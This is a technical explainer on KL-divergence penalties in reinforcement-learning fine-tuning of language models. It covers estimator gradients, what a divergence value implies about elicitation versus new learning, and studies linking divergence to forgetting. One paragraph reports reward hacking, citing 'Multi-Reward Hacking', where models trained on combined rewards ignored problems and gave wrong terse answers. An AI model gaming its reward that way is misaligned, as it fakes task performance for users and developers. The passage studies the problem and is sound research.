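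Even with k2, a penalty computed separately for each token in the loss uses only ℓ at position *t* and ignores ℓ at later positions. Suppose both models choose the first word with the same probabilities, but the tuned model then diverges by 20 nats after word A and by 1 nat after word B. Choosing B more often would lower the sequence-level KL, but the token-by-token loss gives no gradient toward that choice because the log-ratio at the first word is zero.

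Researchers disagree on whether to restore the missing terms. Zhang and Ba argue against it for reasoning models, where responses are long and rewards reliable, because each token would then be penalized for the divergence of all later tokens. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, support it, arguing that an early token causes later divergence.

Yao and colleagues also found a problem with the simplest way of restoring them, which is to put k1 in the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RLVR method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. If the KL penalty is already in the reward, this rescales the penalty too. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by β times k1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β, so a β of 0.001 has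 the same effect as a β of 1. Yao and colleagues instead normalise the reward alone and add the sum of later log-ratios afterwards. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, this raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts and left the model closer to its reference than a penalty in the loss did.

### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions, starting with a toy model small enough to compute the exact gradient. The model generates strings of 0s and 1s, and its two parameters determine how the probability that the next digit is 1 depends on the number of 1s so far. Across 200 trials of 1,000 strings each, k1 in the reward was the only combination whose gradient had little bias, while k3 in the reward had the most bias.

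They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They rewarded correct final answers and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The current version of each model wrote all of its training responses. They did not divide rewards by a standard deviation, so the problem with GRPO did not arise.

- **k1 in the loss** made training unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1 and trained normally at 0.05, with accuracy close to that of a run without a penalty, as the zero gradient predicts. (The text and a figure caption disagree about Qwen at 0.1.)
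- **k3 in the reward** led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β.
- **k3 in the loss** trained stably despite its bias. Shah and colleagues suggest the reason is that it still pulls each next-token distribution towards the reference, only with the other direction of KL.
- **k1 in the reward** also trained stably, and it gave the most accurate models.

The two stable configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were compared on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, Qwen's average scores with k1 in the reward were higher than with k3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on science (4%). Both models did better with k1 in the reward in both subject areas, but these results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient helps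 most outside the training domain.

A further test on Qwen put each estimator in both the reward and the loss. At β = 0.1, every configuration with the correct gradient beat k3 in the loss. Using k1 in the reward alone was best on mathematics, and using k3 in both places was best on science. This is good evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice between k1 and k3 itself.

It is weaker evidence about which direction of KL to penalise, because the same β can mean a different strength of penalty in each direction. In the earlier example of a problem that the reference model solves in 10% of attempts, the optimum at β = 0.1 solved it more than 99.9% of the time, at 2.3 nats. Tang and Munos give the formula for the optimum under KL(reference || tuned), which k3 in the loss would reach if the whole answer were one choice. That optimum solves the problem 91% of the time, at 1.8 nats.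 At β = 1 the order reverses, and k3 in the loss allows the larger change, with a solve rate of 32% against 23%. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose, so part of the gap between their two stable configurations could exist because one penalty was effectively weaker.

Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting training reward against the measured KL(tuned || reference). They trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model on MATH and found that, at β = 0.001, using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves. They attribute this to the two directions of KL being nearly equal when the models are close. They didn't test other subjects, so their result doesn't contradict the results on science questions.

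The difference was clear in an experiment that trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B one, where the 8B model started much further from its reference. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced KL(tuned || reference), while using k3 in the loss reduced it only a little. A gradient that also included each token's effect on later tokens reduced it even faster.

### Text from an older copy of the model

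All of this assumes that the current model generated the text. When an older copy generated it, none of the four configurations has the correct sequence-level gradient. Shah and colleagues tested them in this setting on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but unstable with each of the other two configurations and without any penalty. A penalty with a biased gradient can therefore still be useful, here mainly for stabilising training.

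*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a correction for k3 in the loss. It multiplies each token's k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older copy that generated the text. This is the usual correction for training on text from an older copy. The ratio depends on the current model's parameters, so automatic differentiation also computes its gradient, which supplies the missing second term. The correction therefore changes training even when the two models are identical and the ratio equals 1.

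The corrected version also removes some extreme updates. If a token is 1,000 times less likely under the tuned model than under the reference, ordinary k3 in the loss pushes its probability up with a weight of 999. In the corrected version, the *r* terms cancel, and the weight is the log-ratio, 6.9, times the correction for sampling from an older copy of the model. DeepSeek blames the large weights for noisy updates and unstable training. The corrected version still omits each token's effect on later tokens.

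### What developers do now

Practice in 2025 and 2026 varies widely. Some developers keep the penalty in the loss but replace k3 with k2. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025), which studies models that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports better stability and accuracy after the switch. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k3 produced rare, extreme spikes that derailed training, while k2 stayed smooth. That paper studies diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right, and applies the estimator to whole sequences, where k3 performs worst.

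Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's own recent parameters. This change and their top-*k* estimator together raised a 1.5B reasoning model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. According to their equations, if the gradient is steady, the gap between the model and the average becomes constant while both keep moving. In that case, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but not how far it ends up from the original model.

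Many developers have dropped the penalty. According to a 2026 lecture by RLHF Book, GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 do without one. So does *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for models that work in a computer terminal. According to the lecture, a small penalty made collapses in Tmax less severe but lowered the reward. Tmax instead ignores tokens for which the model in training and the copy that generated the text disagree too much. This controls the mismatch between those two but doesn't limit the distance from the starting model. DeepSeek varies the penalty by domain, having found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

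Dropping the KL penalty doesn't always work. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a penalty weight (β) of only 0.0001 prevented this. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, uses a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without the early penalty, the model's choices lost their randomness too soon and its accuracy stopped improving.

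### Why the final KL still needs measuring

The description "trained with a KL penalty" would be accurate for a run with k1 in the loss, even though the penalty there has no effect on average. It would also be accurate for the *ReToolSQL* schedule, even though nothing keeps the model near its reference after step 80.

Even a correct penalty with a fixed β only discourages divergence and doesn't set a limit on it. Multiplying every reward by ten weakens the penalty as much as dividing β by ten. According to the RLHF Book lecture, developers who still use a penalty have gone back to small fixed values of β instead of adjusting it towards a target KL.

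Shah and colleagues measured KL(base || tuned) for their two stable configurations. It stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, on both MATH and biology questions, which fits the direction of KL that each one penalises. Two runs with the same description can therefore end at different distances from the base.

k3 can give the correct KL value but the wrong gradient, so a sensible-looking curve in the training log doesn't show that the penalty works. The logged KL may also be measured against a moving reference, on text from an older copy of the model, or only on the training prompts. The finished model therefore needs a separate measurement against the original reference. A model trained without a penalty needs one too. In a run on OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 shown in the lecture, the KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing.

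## What a divergence value implies about behaviour and new learning

If a developer correctly measures KL(tuned || base) on complete responses, the value limits how much more often the tuned model can do any given thing than the base model did. The developer can't tell from the value whether training taught the model something new or only made it do more often what it could already do.

### The minimum cost of a change in behaviour

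Take any event that someone can check by reading a response, such as the code passing its tests or the final answer being 42. For one prompt, let *q* be the event's probability under the base model and *p* its probability under the tuned model. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}})\;\ge\;p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

To derive this, split the responses into those where the event *E* occurs and those where it doesn't. If it occurs in response *y*, the tuned model's probability for *y* is *p* times its probability given *E*, and the base model's is *q* times its probability given *E*. The log-ratio of *y* therefore has two parts:

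$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)}=\log\frac{p}{q}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid E)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid E)}$$

The same holds for the other responses, with 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. Averaging over the tuned model's responses shows that the KL equals the right-hand side of the bound, plus *p* times the KL between the two models' distributions given *E*, plus (1 − *p*) times the KL between their distributions given that *E* doesn't occur. Neither added term can be negative, so dropping them gives the bound. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which implies that reducing each response to a yes or a no can lower the KL between two models but can't raise it.

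The table gives the minimum KL, in nats, for raising an event from its base probability to three higher ones.

| Base probability | To 10% | To 50% | To 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| e⁻⁵⁰ | 4.7 | 24.3 | 50 |

Making a behaviour occasional requires much less divergence than making it universal. With a divergence of little more than 1 nat, a behaviour that appeared in one in a million of the base model's responses could appear in a tenth of the tuned model's.

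### Turning a rare success into a certain one

When *p* is 1, the bound becomes log(1/*q*). A tuned model can meet it exactly by conditioning on success, which means never producing the base model's unsuccessful responses and keeping the successful ones in their original proportions, so that the added terms are zero. Raising a success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 100% therefore requires a divergence of at least log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

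Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, prove that of all the distributions that always succeed, the reference model's distribution conditioned on success has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. For success rates below 100%, they show that the distribution with the smallest divergence is the exponential reweighting that solves the KL-penalised objective. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) gives the corresponding limit for RLVR, in which the target of training becomes the same conditioned distribution as the penalty shrinks towards zero.

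The divergence can be concentrated in a few tokens. If the base model is conditioned on success, Bayes' rule gives each token a log-ratio equal to the log of the base model's chance of eventual success after that token, minus the log of its chance before it. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts overall, but once in 10 if it starts with a particular substitution. The conditioned model's log-ratio for that first step is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and the log-ratios for the rest of a correct solution add up to 2.3 nats. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) derives the version of this formula for a penalty above zero, where next-token changes also depend on the chance of later success.

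Training usually produces more divergence than the minimum, because it also changes which successful responses the model gives. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, a model trained with reinforcement learning produced an average of 3.2 distinct openings in 16 responses, compared with 15.6 for its base model. If a tuned model always used an opening found in one sixteenth of the base model's successful responses, this preference would add log 16, or about 2.8 nats, to the divergence without helping the model solve any more problems.

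### Selecting the best of n responses

Best-of-*n* sampling changes a model's output without training it. Software draws *n* responses from the base model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The usual formula for the sequence-level KL(best-of-n || base) is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Each response has a value *u*, the share of base-model responses that score below it. If no two responses tie, *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for the base model. The highest of *n* such values has density *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio for the selected response is log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. Under that density, log *u* averages −1/*n*, so the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

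For *n* = 1,000 the result is 5.9 nats. The selected response scores better than a fresh base response 99.9% of the time, even though the base model generated both. A new model trained to imitate these selections perfectly would also be 5.9 nats from the base. A KL of that size can therefore result from selection alone.

Many papers have used the formula log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling from the base model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. In the paper's example, the base model gives two possible answers with equal probability and the reward model scores one higher. However large *n* becomes, the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the model always gives the higher-scoring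 answer.

The formula is accurate when all the scores differ and the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the *n* samples. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With *n* = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion, that is about 0.002 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formula as an upper bound from the data-processing inequality and shows that it is exact if each response has its own score and the scores are continuously distributed.

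The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling assumes that responses rarely repeat and scores rarely tie. Long responses easily meet the first condition, but a pass/fail check violates the second because it gives many responses the same score. Suppose the base model passes once in 1,000 attempts and the software picks at random among tied responses. Best-of-1,000 sampling then passes 63% of the time, and its KL divergence from the base model is 3.7 nats, well below the 5.9 nats the formula gives.

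The divergence depends heavily on the direction of the comparison. Mroueh's bound for KL(base || best-of-n) is *n* − 1 − log *n*, which is 992 nats for *n* = 1,000. The base model returns a response that scores below its own median half the time, but best-of-1,000 almost never does.

### What a small divergence rules out

The data-processing bound also works in reverse, giving the highest probability an event can reach at a measured KL. Suppose the KL on a prompt is 5 nats and the base model gives a particular answer with probability e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 in 10²². The tuned model's probability for that answer can't be above about 11%. A quick version of the calculation, which slightly overstates the limit, is

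$$p\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log 2}{\log(1/q)}$$

If the base model practically never gave an answer, a divergence of 5 nats per response rules out that training made the answer reliable, but not that training raised it to one response in ten. The same divergence is enough to make any behaviour appear in every response if the base model already produced it in at least 0.7% of responses.

The limit therefore depends on *q*, and small values of *q* are hard to establish. If the event is one exact string, a researcher can run the base model on it and add up the token log-probabilities. Most events of interest cover a huge number of strings, such as all the ways of writing a correct proof, so researchers have to sample. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the base model fails in 8,192 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3.7 in 10,000. At that rate,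 a KL of 5 nats would allow the tuned model to succeed 71% of the time. Thousands of base-model failures and a modest KL therefore can't show that the tuned model still mostly fails.

A very small KL limits how much behaviour can change, even without *q*. By Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for bounded rewards, the probability of any event changes by at most the square root of half the KL. At 0.02 nats per response, the frequency of any behaviour on that prompt can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it no longer restricts the change.

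Mroueh extends this to rewards without a fixed maximum. If the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2 KL), or about 3.2σ at 5 nats. A better training algorithm can't raise this limit, because it follows from the reward's distribution under the reference model.

### Why a large divergence doesn't establish new learning

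After training, a model might give a random 128-bit key whenever someone asks for it. The base model could only guess the key, with a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. If the trained model always gives the correct key, its KL divergence from the base model on that request is 128 log 2, or about 89 nats.

The second round changes only the style of the model's answers, with an average KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token. Shifting the choice between two equally good words from 50–50 to 72–28 produces that much divergence. Over a 1,000-token response, the total is 100 nats.

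The style change has the larger KL, although the model learned no fact from it. The model that learned the key gained information that the base model can't have had. Dividing by length would separate these two cases, but it doesn't solve the problem in general. A tuned model that always opened its answers with the same rare greeting could have as high a KL per token as the one that learned the key.

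A large divergence can also come from training that made the model worse. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for a second property, such as brevity. Adding the two rewards often produced models that ignored the problem, including one that answered a question about remainders with an unexplained and wrong "1". Li and colleagues therefore train briefly on each reward alone and give priority to the one that moves the model least, because they expect shortcuts to cause large shifts. This procedure picked correctness in every setting they tested. They tested only a few pairs of rewards, but in those settings the reward that was easier to exploit moved the model more.

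### How an average over prompts dilutes a new fact

The 89 nats for the key apply only to prompts that ask for it. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for it and training changed nothing else, the average KL over prompts is about 0.009 nats. A style change of 100 nats on every prompt gives an average more than 11,000 times as large.

A researcher would need to test a very large number of prompts to measure that 0.009. A random set of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no request for the key, and the measured KL would then be zero.

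*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) makes the same point about prediction error. If a model learns a rule that applies to a small share of inputs, its average loss improves only in proportion to that share, even if the rule helps a lot on those inputs.

A small divergence also rules out less when it is an average over prompts. If the average KL is 5 nats, at most a tenth of the prompts can have a KL of 50 nats or more, but there is no fixed limit on the KL for any single prompt. Calculating the 11% limit in the earlier example therefore requires the KL for that specific prompt.

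### Elicitation or learning

Eliciting an ability means getting a model to use something it could already do. Some researchers think this is most of what reinforcement learning does for reasoning. If the base model succeeds with probability *q*, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average. Conditioning the model on success makes success certain with the smallest possible KL divergence, ln(1/*q*). On this reading, a divergence of about 6.9 nats corresponds to replacing an average search of 1,000 attempts with a single attempt.

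The main evidence comes from pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an influential 2025 result by Yue and colleagues, in which models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given a few attempts, but the base models often caught up when given many. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B model, always choosing its most likely token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With random sampling, the model from before reinforcement learning solved 23.5% of them on one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts.

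Wu and colleagues allowed many more attempts per problem. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the reasoning model ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for its reference model. Both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. The reference model had already been post-trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, so the result concerns what reinforcement learning added after that stage.

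A more direct test is to change the base model's output without training it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of each response. For the base model Olmo-3-7B, these tokens together made up a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on 500 competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning reached 75%. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the cue token from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. By the data-processing bound, these two shifts require a KL divergence of at least 0.7 and 1.2 nats respectively. A large gain in accuracy can therefore come with a very small divergence if the base model already has a way of working that it seldom starts.

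*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) gets a similar result with an algorithm that favours responses with high overall probability under the base model. It reports single-attempt accuracy on a par with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. But in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*'s tests, which limited responses to 8,192 tokens, this kind of sampling didn't consistently beat always choosing the most likely token.

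There is also evidence that training does more than select among answers the base model could already produce. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. One 7B model trained with reinforcement learning solved 21% of the 99 problems that its base model had failed to solve. This result is harder to explain by selection, though not impossible, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of those 99 problems at about that rate, and selection could make such rare successes reliable with a divergence of about 7 nats.

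*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper interprets this as the discovery of new reasoning paths, but making existing solutions more likely can produce the same pattern. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 5%, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 28% to 81%, even if the model uses the same solutions as before. Pass@*k* results at much larger values of *k* would be needed to support the paper's interpretation.

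Pure elicitation doesn't fit all the results either. Wu and colleagues prove that exact reweighting can't lower the chance of success on any problem, for any number of attempts. But a later version of ProRL failed on 175 problems that its reference had solved, and solved only 48 that its reference never solved. Sampling noise could account for some of these differences, but the imbalance suggests that training made some correct solutions much rarer.

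*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that covers both sides of the debate, includes the argument that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. But language models calculate probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so without truncation every finite string is a possible response, as Wu and colleagues point out. If "outside" means zero probability, the argument is too broad, because it would count even teaching the 128-bit key as elicitation. The base model could also have produced that key, with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

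A model that had learned nothing would pass this test. If it picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 130,000, it would give any particular 20-token answer a probability of about e⁻²³⁶, so training it to give that answer with certainty would produce a finite KL divergence of about 236 nats.

KL therefore measures how far probabilities moved and does not distinguish elicitation from learning. Wu and colleagues distinguish them with a threshold, counting a problem as accessible only if the model's success rate is above it. This is sensible, but the threshold reflects how much searching someone is willing to do. If a problem takes a million attempts, a laboratory with an automatic checker can still find the solution, but a person using a chatbot can't.

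Even a high base probability doesn't prove prior knowledge. Suppose a base model has no information about whether a statement is true and answers "true" half the time. Training it to always give the right answer adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence, which is less than many changes of style add. The base model also scores well on pass@*k*, since it has a 97% chance of giving the right answer at least once in five attempts. Both measures therefore suggest that training elicited existing knowledge, even though the model learned a new fact.

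### Measuring base success rates

The most useful figure to report alongside a KL value is the base model's success rate on the same task. If the base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, making it solve the problem reliably requires a KL divergence of at least 3 nats, and elicitation is a plausible explanation for the gain. If the base model never succeeds in 100,000 attempts and the tuned model nearly always does, it is much less plausible that post-training only selected among solutions the base model could already produce.

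Such a test needs to give the base model a fair chance, including a suitable prompt and enough room to finish its answer, and to compare its success rate with guessing. Guessing would produce a 25% success rate on four-option questions, whereas a 5% success rate on problems with numerical answers may reflect some real ability.

The checker's accuracy matters more as the number of attempts grows. Wu and colleagues warn that many benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning, and that even rare false passes can affect the results of very large searches. *Primitives and Paths* therefore treats success over many attempts as a proxy for what a base model can do rather than a definition of it.

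### Log-ratios on the correct answer

The log-ratio of the correct answer shows whether training moved probability towards it. The model that learned the 128-bit key and the model that changed only its style have almost the same KL value, but the log-ratio of the key is about 89 nats for the first and about zero for the second.

The log-ratio also helps with facts that are easy to guess. If the tuned model gives the right answer to a true/false question with probability 0.99 and the base model with 0.5, the log-ratio is only 0.68 nats. One such question proves little, but if the log-ratio is positive for the correct answers to hundreds of unrelated questions and negative for the wrong ones, the tuned model is using information about the answers that the base model wasn't. That information may still have been latent in the base model, so a researcher would also need to try better prompts on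 the base model.

For long solutions, researchers can compare the probabilities that the trained model and its reference assign to a correct solution from another source. Wu and colleagues did this for ProRL, using reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On olympiad problems that ProRL solved but its reference did not, training raised the log-probability of R1's reasoning by about 0.10 nats per token. On the 2024 AIME problems that neither model solved, training lowered the log-probability of Claude's reasoning by about 0.53 nats per token.

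But these log-ratios include the style of the model that wrote the reasoning, and 0.10 nats per token is the same size as the style change in the earlier example. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens when assessing a capability, because models learn the expected format early and quickly. That works well for a key or a date. For a problem that requires reasoning, the probability of the final answer depends on the text before it. Both models therefore need to score the answer after the same reasoning, or each needs to generate its own reasoning many times.

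Donoway and colleagues also propose a measurement that uses the course of training instead of its end points. In supervised training, they add up the model's loss on each example just before training on it, then subtract the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference, called excess description length, estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbed from the data. Random labels give a value near zero even if the model memorises them, which could produce a large KL on the training prompts.

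The hope is that a latent ability needs very little data to surface. One example may be enough to show a model that the expected reply to "What is 2 + 2?" is "4" and not "a simple addition problem", whereas a new skill with many parts needs examples of each part. The paper supports this with simplified mathematical models and leaves the empirical tests to a companion paper. The value depends on the training algorithm, and calculating it requires the training record, so someone who has only the two finished models can't calculate it.

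## Training experiments on forgetting and reward optimization

KL divergence doesn't distinguish new learning from a change of style, but it might still predict the side effects of training. Researchers have mainly tested whether it predicts forgetting, in which a model gets worse at tasks it could do before, and over-optimisation, in which a model's score on an imperfect reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls.

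### Forgetting old tasks while learning a new one

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (calling outside software correctly). They also trained OpenVLA, a 7B robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. Both methods used the same prompts, and they trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

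To measure forgetting, the team tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and code, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on these tests nearly unchanged. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting. When the new task was mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in scores on the other benchmarks.

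Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods and chose KL(base || tuned), measured on prompts from the new task. The base is the model before this round of training, which in the language experiments was already instruction-tuned. For the language models, a quadratic function of this KL accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71).

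The relation between KL and forgetting is empirical, because the KL on one set of prompts doesn't limit how much the model changes on others. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain it. If the relation holds, a developer could watch for forgetting without testing every task the model could do before.

### A toy task with many right answers

Reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of compute, so the team also built a much smaller experiment called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, any even digit is correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, with 500 images of each. Then they trained it further on parity alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

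Because any digit of the right parity counts as correct, networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in KL. Suppose the base network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 on images of even digits. A tuned network that always answers 0 on those images is perfectly accurate and has a KL(tuned || base) of 1.83 nats. A network that answers 0 or 4 with equal probability is just as accurate but has a KL of 1.14 nats, and one that spreads its answers evenly over all five even digits has a KL of 0.22 nats.

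Shenfeld and colleagues trained models to label digits by parity, using either SFT or reinforcement learning. One set of SFT runs always used the label 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, while another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. When they plotted forgetting against KL(base || tuned), all the runs fell on a single curve, with an R² of 0.96.

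They compared this with other predictors in the same task. R² was 0.93 for KL(tuned || base), so the direction of the KL divergence made little difference. It was 0.80 for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and between 0.34 and 0.58 for measures of how far the network's weights or internal activations had moved.

### What the oracle test adds to the correlation

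KL and forgetting could be correlated across runs because longer training, or training at a higher learning rate, increases both, even if neither causes the other. To test the role of KL more directly, Shenfeld and colleagues kept SFT as the method and changed its labels. For each image, they calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base network's, which they call the oracle distribution, and drew the training labels from it.

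They define "closest" by KL(base || tuned). That divergence is infinite for any perfectly accurate network, because the base gives some probability to digits of the wrong parity. But as accuracy approaches 100%, the distribution that minimises it approaches the base distribution conditioned on success, which also minimises KL(tuned || base) at 100% accuracy. In the example above, this distribution is uniform over the five correct digits.

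SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than the other SFT runs, and less than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy, so SFT is not inherently bad for old skills. Networks trained with SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network on both tasks. Forgetting therefore depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

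This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of KL. Labels that agree with the base network's existing preferences also require smaller corrections during training, and these smaller corrections could themselves protect the old skill. Both tests used the toy network, so they don't establish the cause of forgetting in language models.

### Why reinforcement learning moved less

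In reinforcement learning, a model trains on responses it has just generated, known as on-policy training. It also learns from wrong responses, whereas SFT uses only good examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry questions. A method that trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while one that included wrong responses but took all its responses from outside sources behaved much like SFT. At the same chemistry score, the on-policy methods had a much smaller KL from the base.

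They also prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges to the distribution with the smallest KL(tuned || base) among those that always succeed. Each step moves the model towards its current distribution conditioned on success, and repeating these steps leads to that solution. The proof assumes a family of distributions that neural networks don't generally form, so it explains why training tends towards such solutions but doesn't guarantee that it reaches them. The proof also concerns KL(tuned || base), whereas KL(base || tuned) was the best predictor of forgetting.

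### A weaker relation in a second study

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but the relation between forgetting and KL was less regular. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1B to 8B parameters on one of three tasks: following formatting instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets.

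Each model went through three kinds of training. Ordinary SFT used correct responses from a 70B Llama model, "Self-SFT" used correct responses from the initial model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO. For the two smallest models, KL(base || tuned) was estimated from 100 examples of the target task. The table gives the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points, with the KL in brackets.

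| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 (796.7) | 24.2 (1,254.7) | −0.6 (70.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 (25.0) | 6.2 (47.8) | 0.6 (1.5) |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 (3.0) | 11.9 (9.2) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 (896.1) | 29.5 (846.6) | 0.9 (34.9) |

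The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line. Shenfeld and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.71 with a quadratic curve.

GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the larger KL caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. KL is an even less reliable guide to forgetting when comparing different tasks. Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, at a KL of 3, while Llama lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown, at a KL of 71.

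Part of the gap between the studies comes from how they pooled their runs. KL is far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, but forgetting is not. When calculated separately for each task from the table, the correlation is about 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. Each correlation rests on only six runs, and much of it comes from the difference between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. Still, these results suggest that KL predicts forgetting better within a single task than across tasks.

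The toy experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues was well suited to finding a clean curve because all its runs started from one network and learned one task, and the hundreds of runs per method ranged from little training to a lot. Chen and colleagues had one run for each combination of model, method and task. Their design shows less about what happens as training continues, but more about whether a given KL value means the same thing in different settings.

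### Correct answers from the initial model

Self-SFT trains on correct responses from the initial model. These are samples from that model's distribution conditioned on success, as the oracle labels were in ParityMNIST. If the toy result carried over, Self-SFT should have forgotten less than GRPO, but it forgot more in all six rows.

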